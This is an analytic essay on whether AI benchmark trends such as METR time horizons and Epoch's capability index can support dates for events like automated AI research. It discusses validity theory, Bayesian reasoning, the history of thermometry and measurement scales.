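# Whether benchmarks can support AI timeline predictions without a causal model of intelligence

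## Benchmarks, timeline predictions and the steps between them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be mathematics problems, programming jobs or visual puzzles, and the score is often the share of tasks a system gets right. Scores tend to rise from one generation of systems to the next, and forecasters often extend this trend to estimate when AI will reach a larger milestone, such as doing AI research without human help. Critics object that nobody knows what produces intelligence, and that without this knowledge forecasters can't use the trend to predict when AI will achieve anything beyond the test itself.

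*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) states that some tentative extrapolations point to the automation of months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument, given in an endnote, extrapolates the trend in AI models' time horizons and includes no account of how the systems work. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, devised this measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster rate continues until mid-2028, the horizon will reach several months of expert work, which is as long as many AI research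 projects take.

Chan and colleagues hedge this claim and warn that success on benchmarks can fail to carry over into real productivity. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the institute where Chan works, reports more broadly that some experts, based on benchmark trends and other evidence, think AI research could be fully automated within a few years. Automating many months-long projects is different from automating the whole field, and the benchmark curve alone is not enough to infer the second from the first.

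### Scores, harnesses and target events

The statistician David Donoho described the Common Task Framework, which *On the Importance of Benchmarking in AI*, a post on a personal blog, treats as a formal version of the benchmark. The framework has public training data, competitors who all attempt the same task, and a referee who automatically scores each entry on test data hidden from competitors. General-purpose language models fit this framework poorly. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for evaluating AI, points out that benchmarking assumes test conditions match the conditions of use. However, people now use one model for a growing range of jobs that no test designer foresaw.

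"The model's score" is shorthand for the score of a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A model that can run its own code and read the error message may solve a programming task that it fails when it has to write the answer in one go.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked. This makes forecasting harder, because forecasters need a curve long enough to extend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, addresses this by inferring a single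 score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from results on many benchmarks. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, instead keeps releasing new versions of its ARC benchmarks, which are puzzle tests built from an explicit idea of what intelligence is.

The inference ends in a timeline prediction, which is a probability distribution over the date of a stated future AI event, called the target event. The wording of the event can change the predicted date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, although a newspaper might well report the two events as the same thing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the first effect of a given kind in the physical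 world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone.

### Four steps from a score to a date

Anyone who reads a date off a benchmark curve takes four steps, usually in a single sentence:

1. from the score to ability on the test's kind of task;
2. from ability on that kind of task to ability in general;
3. from present ability to future ability;
4. from future ability to the target event.

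The step from a benchmark score to the ability it is meant to test is often unreliable. A model may have seen the test questions, or similar ones, in its training data. Transformer's *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* calls such contamination "basically inevitable", even when no developer cheats, because nobody can thoroughly clean training sets of that size. It adds that few benchmarks use statistics to compare models, so a gap between two scores may be noise. Readers can also misunderstand the unit of measurement. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) opens with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR gives a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks, not how long the model can work unattended. METR (2026), a note on the method's limitations by one of its main authors, sets out to correct that misreading.

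Inferring general ability from the tested tasks is harder. *Theory Trace Card* (2026), a paper on tests of social skill in language models, describes a "systemic validity illusion" in which readers take narrow success for broad competence when nobody has spelled out what a capability consists of. Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critique of METR's measure, gives a reason to expect benchmark scores to systematically overstate what AI can do. A task can go into an automatic test only if somebody already knows exactly what would count as a solution. Such tasks tend to be easier than open ones, and developers can train a model against the known criteria until it does well.

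If Scholl is right, the error in a forecast depends on whether the measured horizon is overstated by a constant factor. If every system's true horizon is an eighth of the measured one and the horizon doubles every three months, the forecast is only nine months too early, since a factor of eight is three doublings. If the factor grows as systems improve, the measured growth rate is also wrong, and moving the predicted date by a fixed amount won't correct it.

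Predicting future ability from present ability requires trend extrapolation, which extends a fitted curve beyond the data on the assumption that its form persists. The prediction depends heavily on which stretch of data is used. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little over threefold in a year, and one that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold. The curve's form may also change, because money or computing power runs short or because AI begins to speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had to consider the latter possibility in November 2026. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had accelerated progress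 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, under the most aggressive of their model-based distributions, that outcome had a chance of under 4%.

They then used several new methods to predict when one event, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The predictions ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods extrapolated something other than a benchmark score, such as staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work.

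Even an accurate forecast of future ability doesn't give a date for the target event unless the forecaster knows which score corresponds to that event, and nobody does. The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts concerned the Automated Coder, an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought this required, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one, because he was so impressed by one new model, Claude Opus 4.6. On a plain exponential with the four-month doubling time he assumed, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed among the method's "huge weaknesses" that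 it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

### What a causal model of intelligence would be

The critics want to fill these gaps with a causal model of intelligence, an account of which parts or processes in a system produce its abilities and how changing them would change those abilities. A small piece of such a model is the claim that people fail at long chains of reasoning because they run out of working memory, the capacity to hold intermediate results in mind. The claim implies that extra working memory should help with long chains but do little for recalling facts such as the capital of Peru. An experiment could test this prediction.

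The same example shows why the critics want a causal model. In humans, working memory correlates with overall cognitive ability, so a test of it is a fair proxy for much else. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on *the length of horizons* imagines aliens with vastly larger working memories. Differences in capacity among them might have almost no effect on how well they think, because something else limits their thinking. Someone who knew only the human correlation would learn very little from testing the aliens' working memory. The commenter thinks AI systems are in much the same position, and made the point partly to defend METR, since a measure that describes human minds badly might still suit AI.

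A causal model of intelligence would explain what makes something intelligent, while a definition, such as "the ability to do well across many different tasks", only settles what counts as intelligent. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) would drop the word "intelligence" from evaluation and ask how generally and reliably a model performs. That may well be a better thing to measure, but it doesn't supply a mechanism either. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarks put implicit theoretical assumptions about a capability into practice, so a benchmark's designers can't stay neutral by leaving theory out. Such implicit assumptions are still far from a tested causal model.

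Statistical regularities in scores are a separate category. People who do well on Raven's Matrices, a test of completing abstract visual patterns, tend to do well on other mental tests. Psychologists found this by comparing many test-takers, and the *ADELE technical blog* describes efforts to find similar structure in the scores of many language models. METR's trend is also a regularity, but over time rather than across subjects. Another commenter on Scholl's post compared it to scaling laws, the observed relation between the size of a training run and a model's prediction error, which researchers rely on without deriving it from first principles. Regularities can be very useful, but they don't indicate when they will stop holding.

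The confusion that matters most for timelines is with a causal model of progress: an account of how inputs such as computing power, data and research labour produce better systems. Chan and colleagues use one in their supplement. They write the growth of software quality *A* as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where *E* is effective research labour, λ is the return on adding more of it, and β expresses how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* then varies as A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. With the averages they take from earlier estimates, 1.40 and 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before.

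This is a causal claim about what would happen if someone changed the inputs. It doesn't specify what reasoning is or which part of a model does it. A forecaster may therefore have a causal model of progress without a causal model of intelligence, which weakens the idea that extrapolating trends is the only alternative to a science of the mind. However, defining *A* still requires some judgement about what a gain in ability is worth. Chan and colleagues call it "frustratingly" unclear how *A* should weigh gains in efficiency against gains in capability. To get from more capable systems to more research labour, they assume a proportional relation that they label potentially questionable.

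### Three uses and two theses

Some uses of a benchmark do not need all four steps. A buyer who wants to know which of two models writes better code this month only has to rank them. This requires a fair test and tasks that resemble the buyer's own, but no prediction about future models.

Checking whether AI systems have reached an agreed level doesn't require predicting when they will. Sarma and colleagues suggest that government planners revise any assumptions that rest on longer timelines once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or once they substantially automate more than half of AI research. But someone still has to choose the level, and the case for choosing one level over another may rely on the same doubtful link between ability and event.

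Predicting a date requires every step in the chain from benchmark scores to that date, and critics object to this use of benchmarks. The strong version of the objection is that benchmarks provide no information about dates without a causal model of intelligence. The weak version is that they provide less than their users claim.

At times Scholl seems to hold the strong thesis. He compares using METR's simple tasks to forecasting the moon landing from Paleolithic canoeing records, and he says there is no deep science of intelligence to draw on yet. But he concedes that a measure can be useful without capturing anything fundamental, as long as it varies predictably with what we care about, and he cites Raven's Matrices as an odd proxy that turned out to work. He also allows that a model that cannot operate a computer cursor probably cannot improve itself yet. That gives a little information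 about dates, because it makes self-improvement next week less likely. A single well-attested regularity that helped people date a later event, without a theory behind it, would refute the strong thesis as a general claim.

Some of the people who make and use the measurements support the weak thesis. The METR note says that many readers overstate the precision of the horizon figures and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support. Kokotajlo and colleagues granted in April that the METR trend has flaws, but still called it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. Both statements can be true if the other evidence is poor enough. How far the weak thesis applies depends on the user and the claim. A "tentative" mid-2028 date in an endnote requires much less support from METR's curve than a year-by-year scenario does.

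## The argument that a benchmark is only as informative as the theory behind it

Critics who think benchmarks provide no information about dates without a causal model of intelligence rarely spell out why. Set out in full, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A benchmark score bears on a distant ability, such as running a research programme, only if the two share causes.
2. Nobody can know that they share causes without a model of those causes.
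3. Nobody has such a model for AI systems.
4. Therefore no benchmark score constrains the date at which AI will gain the distant ability.

Hardly anyone claims to have the missing model, so the dispute is mostly about the other two premises.

"Share causes" should be read broadly, because a tested skill may also help bring about the later ability. For example, a commenter on Scholl's *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that an AI that completes longer coding tasks lets its developers run more experiments, one of which may lead to a far more capable AI, possibly one that works on quite different principles. Another commenter objects that "long coding tasks" is a poor category, since some require several creative steps and others don't, and an AI may have mastered only the routine ones. Scholl grants that AI could speed up research by freeing researchers' time, but he counts this as one more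 unknown because nobody can say by how much.

The argument also has a gap. Its premises concern what people know, but someone who doesn't know whether two abilities share causes may still think it fairly likely that they do. The conclusion follows only if a merely probable connection provides no evidence. Scholl is more careful in a footnote, where he writes that if using a mouse and conquering humanity both lie on some common scale of agency, nobody knows this yet, so it can't reduce our uncertainty "much".

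### Canoes and the moon landing

Scholl's argument depends on the difference between the order in which abilities arrive and their timing. He expects simple abilities to arrive before transformative ones, so he accepts benchmarks as evidence of what AI can and can't do now. But he sees much less reason to think that the arrival of a simple ability helps predict when a transformative one will arrive. He compares this to canoeing records, which nobody could have used to predict how many millennia remained until the moon landing.

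He says the forecast would work if simple and transformative skills lay on one continuum, so that each gain in the simple skill was a known amount of progress towards the transformative one. He sees little reason to assume this about METR's time horizon. He also gives the example of judging someone's skill at discovering new mathematics by their skill at grocery shopping, and says that knowing several mathematicians well has taught him how uncorrelated such skills can be.

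Scholl chose the canoe comparison with hindsight. In 1960, records of how much weight rockets could lift would have been useful for dating the moon landing. The analogy doesn't show whether today's benchmarks are more like the canoes or the rockets. But anyone deciding between them needs some idea of what the target event requires, and Scholl says he doesn't know which skills current AI lacks.

The order in which AI gains abilities is also open to dispute. Another commenter points out that humans took millennia to get from cave painting to modern images, while AI quickly became transformative at making pictures, despite memory and learning abilities far below ours. If AI systems can gain advanced abilities before simple ones, a failure at something simple is weaker evidence than Scholl assumes.

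Cognitive psychology gives reason to doubt that humans and AI systems succeed at a test in the same way. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons also succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent comparison, language models and human judges assessed the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but where the evidence was thin, the humans tended to withhold judgment and the models tended to answer confidently. The paper addresses whether general intelligence has already arrived, not when it will, but the news comparison shows how two processes can agree on most cases and differ on the harder ones, which matter most for a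 forecast.

Scholl's concession about Raven's Matrices seriously weakens the premise that only a causal model can establish a connection. Psychologists found that connection by comparing test results, without knowing what produces intelligence. Scholl can accept Raven's Matrices and still reject dates based on benchmarks, but his objection is then to a lack of observed outcomes rather than a lack of theory.

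### Theories of capability

The academic versions of the argument start with what a score implies about a system today. In *Position*, first posted in September 2025, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that anyone who reads a score as evidence of capability already assumes some theory of capability, usually without stating it.

The most common assumption comes from classical test theory, which treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus random error ε:

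φ = θ + ε

An evaluator who simply averages the right answers relies on this theory and counts every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which many standardised exams use, makes the chance of a right answer depend on the question:

P(correct) = σ(aθ − b)

Here θ is the system's ability, *b* reflects the question's difficulty, *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ converts the result into a probability.

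The theory used to interpret a model's answers affects what they show about its abilities. Jo and Wilson tested seven open-source language models on eight tasks. One model was equally accurate on two of them, but its estimated ability under item response theory was higher on the task with harder questions. They also tried two theories that divide capability into separate skills. One attributed poor film recommendations only to weak social reasoning. The other also allowed for gaps in the models' knowledge of the world, and its estimates of their social reasoning were markedly higher.

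This is a smaller problem for benchmarks than it may sound, because plain averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. More importantly, these theories are measurement models, which relate answers to an assumed ability without explaining what produces it or how fast it will grow. The paper therefore doesn't show that a forecaster needs a causal model of intelligence. Jo and Wilson also accept that performance in real use may remain the final test of a benchmark. They want a theory of capability alongside such tests to clarify what a score is supposed to predict.

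One problem they observe does make trends harder to read. Psychologists developed these theories for people and treated mistakes as random noise, which averages out over many questions. AI systems make systematic mistakes that depend on a question's wording, the model's settings and the surrounding text. If newer models are less sensitive to wording, part of a rise in scores may come from that rather than from greater ability at the task.

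### Stronger conclusions need stronger assumptions

A benchmark score supports a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, and more abstract conclusions require stronger assumptions. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) develop this idea from validity theory, the branch of psychological testing concerned with which conclusions a test score justifies.

A researcher who tests how well a model labels photographs can conclude that it would do equally well on new photographs from the same source, provided the test sample is random, large enough, and played no part in building the model. Extending the conclusion to other sets of photographs requires evidence that scores hold up across them. A conclusion about image classification in general also requires an argument that the test captures what image classification is. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask that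 conclusions about a hidden ability, such as reasoning, rest on a theory that explains the ability and relates it to others. They note that decades of work on human cognition show how hard such a theory is to provide.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers long used to measure progress. When a team rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Scores also dropped sharply on other image collections, while rankings remained stable. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better, but not about how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. Researchers learned this by building more tests, without a theory of vision.

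The other example, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, concerns failed predictions. Researchers submitted 160 models that tried to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction, the best model scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for layoffs. These low scores could be partly due to the data, so they don't establish that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The data covered few families relative to the 12,942 features recorded for them, and later interviews turned up causes missing from the surveys. For example, one child had done better at school than predicted thanks to a strong social network outside her immediate family. Similarly, when every current AI system fails a benchmark, the failures may reflect the available methods and data rather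 than a lasting limit.

Freiesleben and Zezulka present their conditions as sufficient and say that weaker ones may be enough. A forecaster might therefore be able to predict an event directly from scores, without making any claim about hidden abilities. But Freiesleben and Zezulka don't analyse any inferences about dates, so the forecaster would have to work out the necessary assumptions without their help.

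### Rival readings of the same scores

More results of the same kind may not help settle what a benchmark measures. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the general reason in his "new riddle of induction". Call a stone "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colors for the first new emerald examined in 2030.

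Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the riddle to AI. A model that does well on questions in law, mathematics and programming may have general ability, or it may only be good at short questions that come with all the necessary material and resemble its training data. Both descriptions fit every answer on the test, but they lead to different predictions about how the model would handle a lawyer's request that requires a search for current cases. A thousand more questions written in the same way wouldn't show which description is correct. Unlike the hypothesis that emeralds are grue, the narrow description of the model is quite plausible.

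Rising benchmark scores also have more than one possible explanation. Systems may be getting better at research, or only at tasks whose answers a program can check, and every score so far is consistent with both.

However, Goodman's riddle also applies to causal models, because any finite set of experiments fits more than one account of a mechanism. If the riddle made benchmarks worthless, it would make theories worthless too. Reynolds concludes only that evaluators should say exactly what they are extending a result to and look for evidence that separates the rival descriptions. They can sample the target cases directly, vary the conditions they suspect matter, draw on background knowledge, or repeat the test on new systems and in later periods. Of these methods, only drawing on background knowledge resembles using a theory. Reynolds also accepts that a score can predict a limited outcome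 without measuring any single underlying capability. But nobody can sample the target cases for the full automation of AI research, so forecasters lack the most direct evidence.

The paper's main claim is that combining two well-supported steps doesn't always produce a well-supported conclusion. Suppose that systems with higher benchmark scores make fewer errors in legal drafts, and that reviewing lawyers catch 90% of the errors across all systems. Even if both findings are correct, the final documents from the best systems may not be nearly free of errors. The best systems may mostly leave out relevant cases, which reviewers easily miss, while the weaker ones invent cases, which reviewers easily catch. The four steps from a benchmark score to a predicted date can fail in the same way, even if separate studies support each of them.

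Statistical patterns in benchmark scores may not be a substitute for a theory of shared causes, because the patterns can change as new kinds of models appear. Reynolds cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models on 12 tests, in which models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. He also cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer of four benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023–2024, but only 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Four benchmarks are too few to establish what replaced the old pattern, but a forecaster who had treated the single factor as permanent would have been wrong within a couple of years.

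A theory doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Jung and colleagues, whose results Reynolds also reports, gave language models questionnaires that psychologists had designed for people. The answers showed the correlations that psychological theory predicts, including a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. But the questionnaires didn't correctly rank the models by their behaviour in corresponding tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. A critic could fairly reply that this was a theory of humans and that a theory of AI would have done better. Even so, the problem emerged only when the answers were compared with actual behaviour.

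### A test with Bayes' rule

If the connection between a benchmark and an event can be more or less probable, Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how informative a score is. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, and a system then passes a new benchmark. If full automation is that close, the forecaster would expect a 90% chance of a pass.

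On one theory, the benchmark requires much the same abilities as research, so a pass has a probability of only 0.3 if the event is far off. The chance that the event is near then rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

On a rival theory, systems can pass by means that have little to do with research, so the probability of a pass is 0.85 even if the event is far off. The same calculation then gives 0.18 / 0.86, or about 21%, so the forecaster learns almost nothing from the pass.

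A forecaster who has no idea which theory is right might give them even odds. The probability of a pass when the event is far off is then 0.575, the average of 0.3 and 0.85, and the result is 0.18 / 0.64, or about 28%. This is below the midpoint of 43% and 21% because the pass also raises the probability of the theory on which passing is easy, from 50% to 67%.

Uncertainty about theory therefore weakens the evidence without removing it, so the pass adds 8 percentage points rather than 23. To get no change, the forecaster would have to be sure that a pass is equally likely whether the event is near or far, or give enough weight to some theory on which a pass is more likely when the event is far off. Those are strong claims about how AI works, and a critic who says that nobody understands how AI works has little basis for making them. A forecaster who refuses to put odds on the two theories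 still gets a range from 21% to 43%, all of it above the starting point.

With the same numbers, a failure is much more informative than a pass. It cuts the chance that the event is near from 20% to under 6%. This fits Scholl's view that benchmarks are better for showing what AI can't yet do than for predicting when the next advances will come.

Passing more such benchmarks adds less evidence than one might expect. Suppose a system passes three that all depend on the same theory. A forecaster who treats each pass as independent evidence of equal strength would reach 49%. The correct figure is 36%, because if passing is easy for reasons unrelated to research, all three results mislead in the same way. When scores on many benchmarks rise together, they are therefore weaker evidence than the number of benchmarks suggests.

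The calculation considers only two theories, gives the event the same prior probability under both, and sets the chance of a pass at 0.9 under both if the event is near. It also concerns a single pass-or-fail result, not the extension of a curve. Its most important assumption is that the forecaster can estimate how likely a pass would be if the event were far off. In their best reply, critics correctly point out that 0.3 and 0.85 are invented. The example shows that a benchmark can be evidence without an established theory, but it doesn't show how much evidence any real benchmark provides.

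METR's follow-up work found similar trends in several other kinds of task. One commenter on Scholl's post called this "maybe" a 2:1 update from a 1:1 prior on whether time horizons work across domains, which raises the probability from 50% to 67%. The commenter still thought METR's results were approximately no evidence of how well today's systems would do at the abilities that matter most, such as inventing new science or taking over the world.

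### Thermometers before thermodynamics

The history of the thermometer is the strongest objection to the premise that knowing a connection requires a model of its causes. Scientists made thermometers reliable before they had a correct theory of heat. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, explains why this was difficult. Scientists could see only the height of a liquid, so they needed a law relating height to temperature, but they couldn't test that law without already knowing the temperature. The choice of liquid also affected the reading. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26, although all three agreed at 0 and 100.

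Early attempts to settle the matter relied on theory. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions, calculated the expected temperature, and found that mercury's readings came closest to it. His calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each additional degree. John Dalton rejected this assumption because of his own theory that heat is a material substance, which physicists later abandoned too.

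In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault made more progress by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test because two instruments made of different glass could differ by more than six degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault chose air, without relying on any theory of heat. In 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute temperature scale based on the theory of heat engines and calculated it from Regnault's observations. In this case, measurement came first and helped to build the theory. Thalos, a philosopher of science, argues more generally that establishing a quantity by measurement is in an important sense prior to theorising about it.

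Researchers can check benchmarks as Regnault checked thermometers, by testing whether two instruments of the same type agree. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" compared ImageNet's original test set with a rebuilt one and found that the two ranked models in the same order but gave them different scores. Researchers can run the same check on a programming benchmark without a theory of intelligence.

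Defenders of the premise can reply that scientists could repeatedly test a thermometer against recurring events, such as water boiling. The full automation of AI research has never happened, so nobody knows what scores come before it. If several benchmarks agree, they probably measure something consistently, but their agreement doesn't show how far that something is from full automation. A commenter on Scholl's post ran into the same difficulty with a proposal to rate AI systems and puzzles like chess players, based on which beats the other. If every system loses to a puzzle, the ratings barely limit how hard it could be.

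A later episode from Chang's book is a closer parallel to forecasting. Ordinary thermometers didn't work in kilns and furnaces, so the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured high temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank. According to NYU's notes on that chapter, Chang considers each of the standards his critics preferred as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and finds that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Regnault's tests stopped far below the heat of a kiln and never showed that air expands evenly with temperature. Still, anyone could compare two instruments by putting them in the same kiln, and forecasters can't yet do anything similar with the automation of AI research.

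This reply is convincing, but it changes the argument. The problem is now that forecasters lack outcomes to check against, and they could make up for that with a causal model of intelligence, but also with lesser events that have already happened. One commenter on Scholl's post says that time horizons explain why "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and leave the code to an AI, caught on when it did. That explanation came after the fact, so it is much weaker evidence than a prediction. But if forecasters used the trend to correctly date several such events in advance, they would have some reason to trust it for later ones. How much reason would depend on how closely the lesser events resembled the target, and judging that takes at least a rough theory.

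## What a benchmark score measures: order, distance and rate

Two benchmarks may rank AI systems in the same order but show different amounts of improvement over a year. Similarly, mercury and alcohol thermometers give different readings in the same bath, though both read higher in the hotter of two baths. The difference matters for forecasting because a forecaster who extends a curve relies on the amounts as well as the order.

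### Which claims need which scale

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only order. The runner in second place was slower than the winner, but could have finished a stride or a lap behind. On an interval scale, equal differences also represent equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 isn't twice 50. A ratio scale has a true zero, as weight does, so a four-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram bag in any unit.

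Saying that one AI system is better than another requires only a ranking. Calling a new model a big jump, or saying that progress is speeding up, requires comparing how far apart systems are. Calling a model "twice as capable" also requires a scale with a true zero. So does calling progress "exponential", because exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period.

A count of right answers has a true zero, but this doesn't mean the ability behind the answers has one. In *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) gives the example of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. The first has 50% more right answers. Measured by the odds of a right answer, 6:4 against 4:6, the first is 2.25 times as strong. Neither number is a believable ratio of their maths abilities, though the first person is probably better.

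Lewis explains the difference by splitting the inference into two steps, from the measurement to the thing measured, and from there to what people care about. A positive correlation at each step is usually enough to preserve order, but distances are preserved only if both relationships are close to laws. For example, a sprint time gives a ratio scale of speed, and speed helps in football, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't a 10% better footballer.

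People can sometimes compare distances without a unit. Lewis points out that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, someone can reasonably call one AI release a bigger advance than another. Such comparisons support some claims about big jumps, but they don't provide a rate of progress that anyone could extrapolate.

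### Units that depend on the choice of tasks

The units of most benchmarks depend on which tasks the designer chose. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post on the same forum, compares benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some regions and compresses others. If a designer includes many problems of about the same difficulty, a small gain in ability at that level produces a large gain in score.

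Lizka's main example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, which had 300 problems in its three main tiers when she looked at it in December 2025. A system that solves half of them isn't halfway to automating mathematics. If the best score suddenly rises by 20 percentage points, or 60 problems, the cause may be a real acceleration in mathematical ability or a single new skill that let the system solve 60 similar problems. To tell which, someone has to look at the problems the system solved.

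Even the order of two systems can be unclear. In Lizka's example, one system solves about 40% of the problems in the main tiers and 20% in an extra-difficult fourth tier, while another solves 60% in the main tiers and 5% in the fourth. Which is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems get.

Lizka is less worried about some measures, including quantities that exist outside the test, such as an AI agent's profits, how much faster people work with AI help, or METR's time horizon (though Lewis disputes that last example). She is also less worried about ratings specific to an activity, such as Elo ratings in chess, and about a few benchmarks whose designers followed a principle when sampling tasks. She advises against extending trend lines at all for ordinary collections of tasks.

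Lewis explains that Elo chess ratings can be converted into strengths on a ratio scale, where doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. This is a natural unit for chess ability because being good at chess is nearly the same thing as winning games. But a system that beats another in 1,000 programming contests for every one it loses isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at programming.

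### How the Epoch Capabilities Index sets its distances

Epoch AI's index is an attempt to get consistent distances out of many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model *m*, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, on the same scale. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

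The remaining symbol, α_b, is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores change around that midpoint. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a puzzle test with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, and a score of 60% might come from a strong model on a hard test or a weak model on an easy one. Epoch therefore estimates all these values together, looking for those that best reproduce the whole table of scores. It can compare tests through the models that took several of them, and models through the tests they share. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which minimised the squared errors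 on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The current version uses Bayesian statistics and gives each model a range of plausible values. Neither version uses release dates or computing power.

Benchmark scores don't determine the zero or the unit of the capability scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage differences between models are meaningless because they depend on the convention. GPT-5 is 19% above the original GPT-4 on the current scale (150 against 126.2), but 66% above it on the scale used in the 2025 paper (2.65 against 1.60).

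Ratios of distances are more stable. The distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.25 times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 in the paper, and it is 1.19 times in the current index, which uses newer data and a different fitting method.

These distances depend on the choice of σ. Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 99% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On the logistic curve, the second model is 2 units above the first, and the third is another 2.6 units above the second. If scores instead rose in a straight line until they reached 100%, the two gaps would be in the ratio 38 to 11, so the second gap would be less than a third of the first instead of larger. Ho and colleagues found that both shapes fitted their data about equally well, with R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the straight line with cut-off ends.

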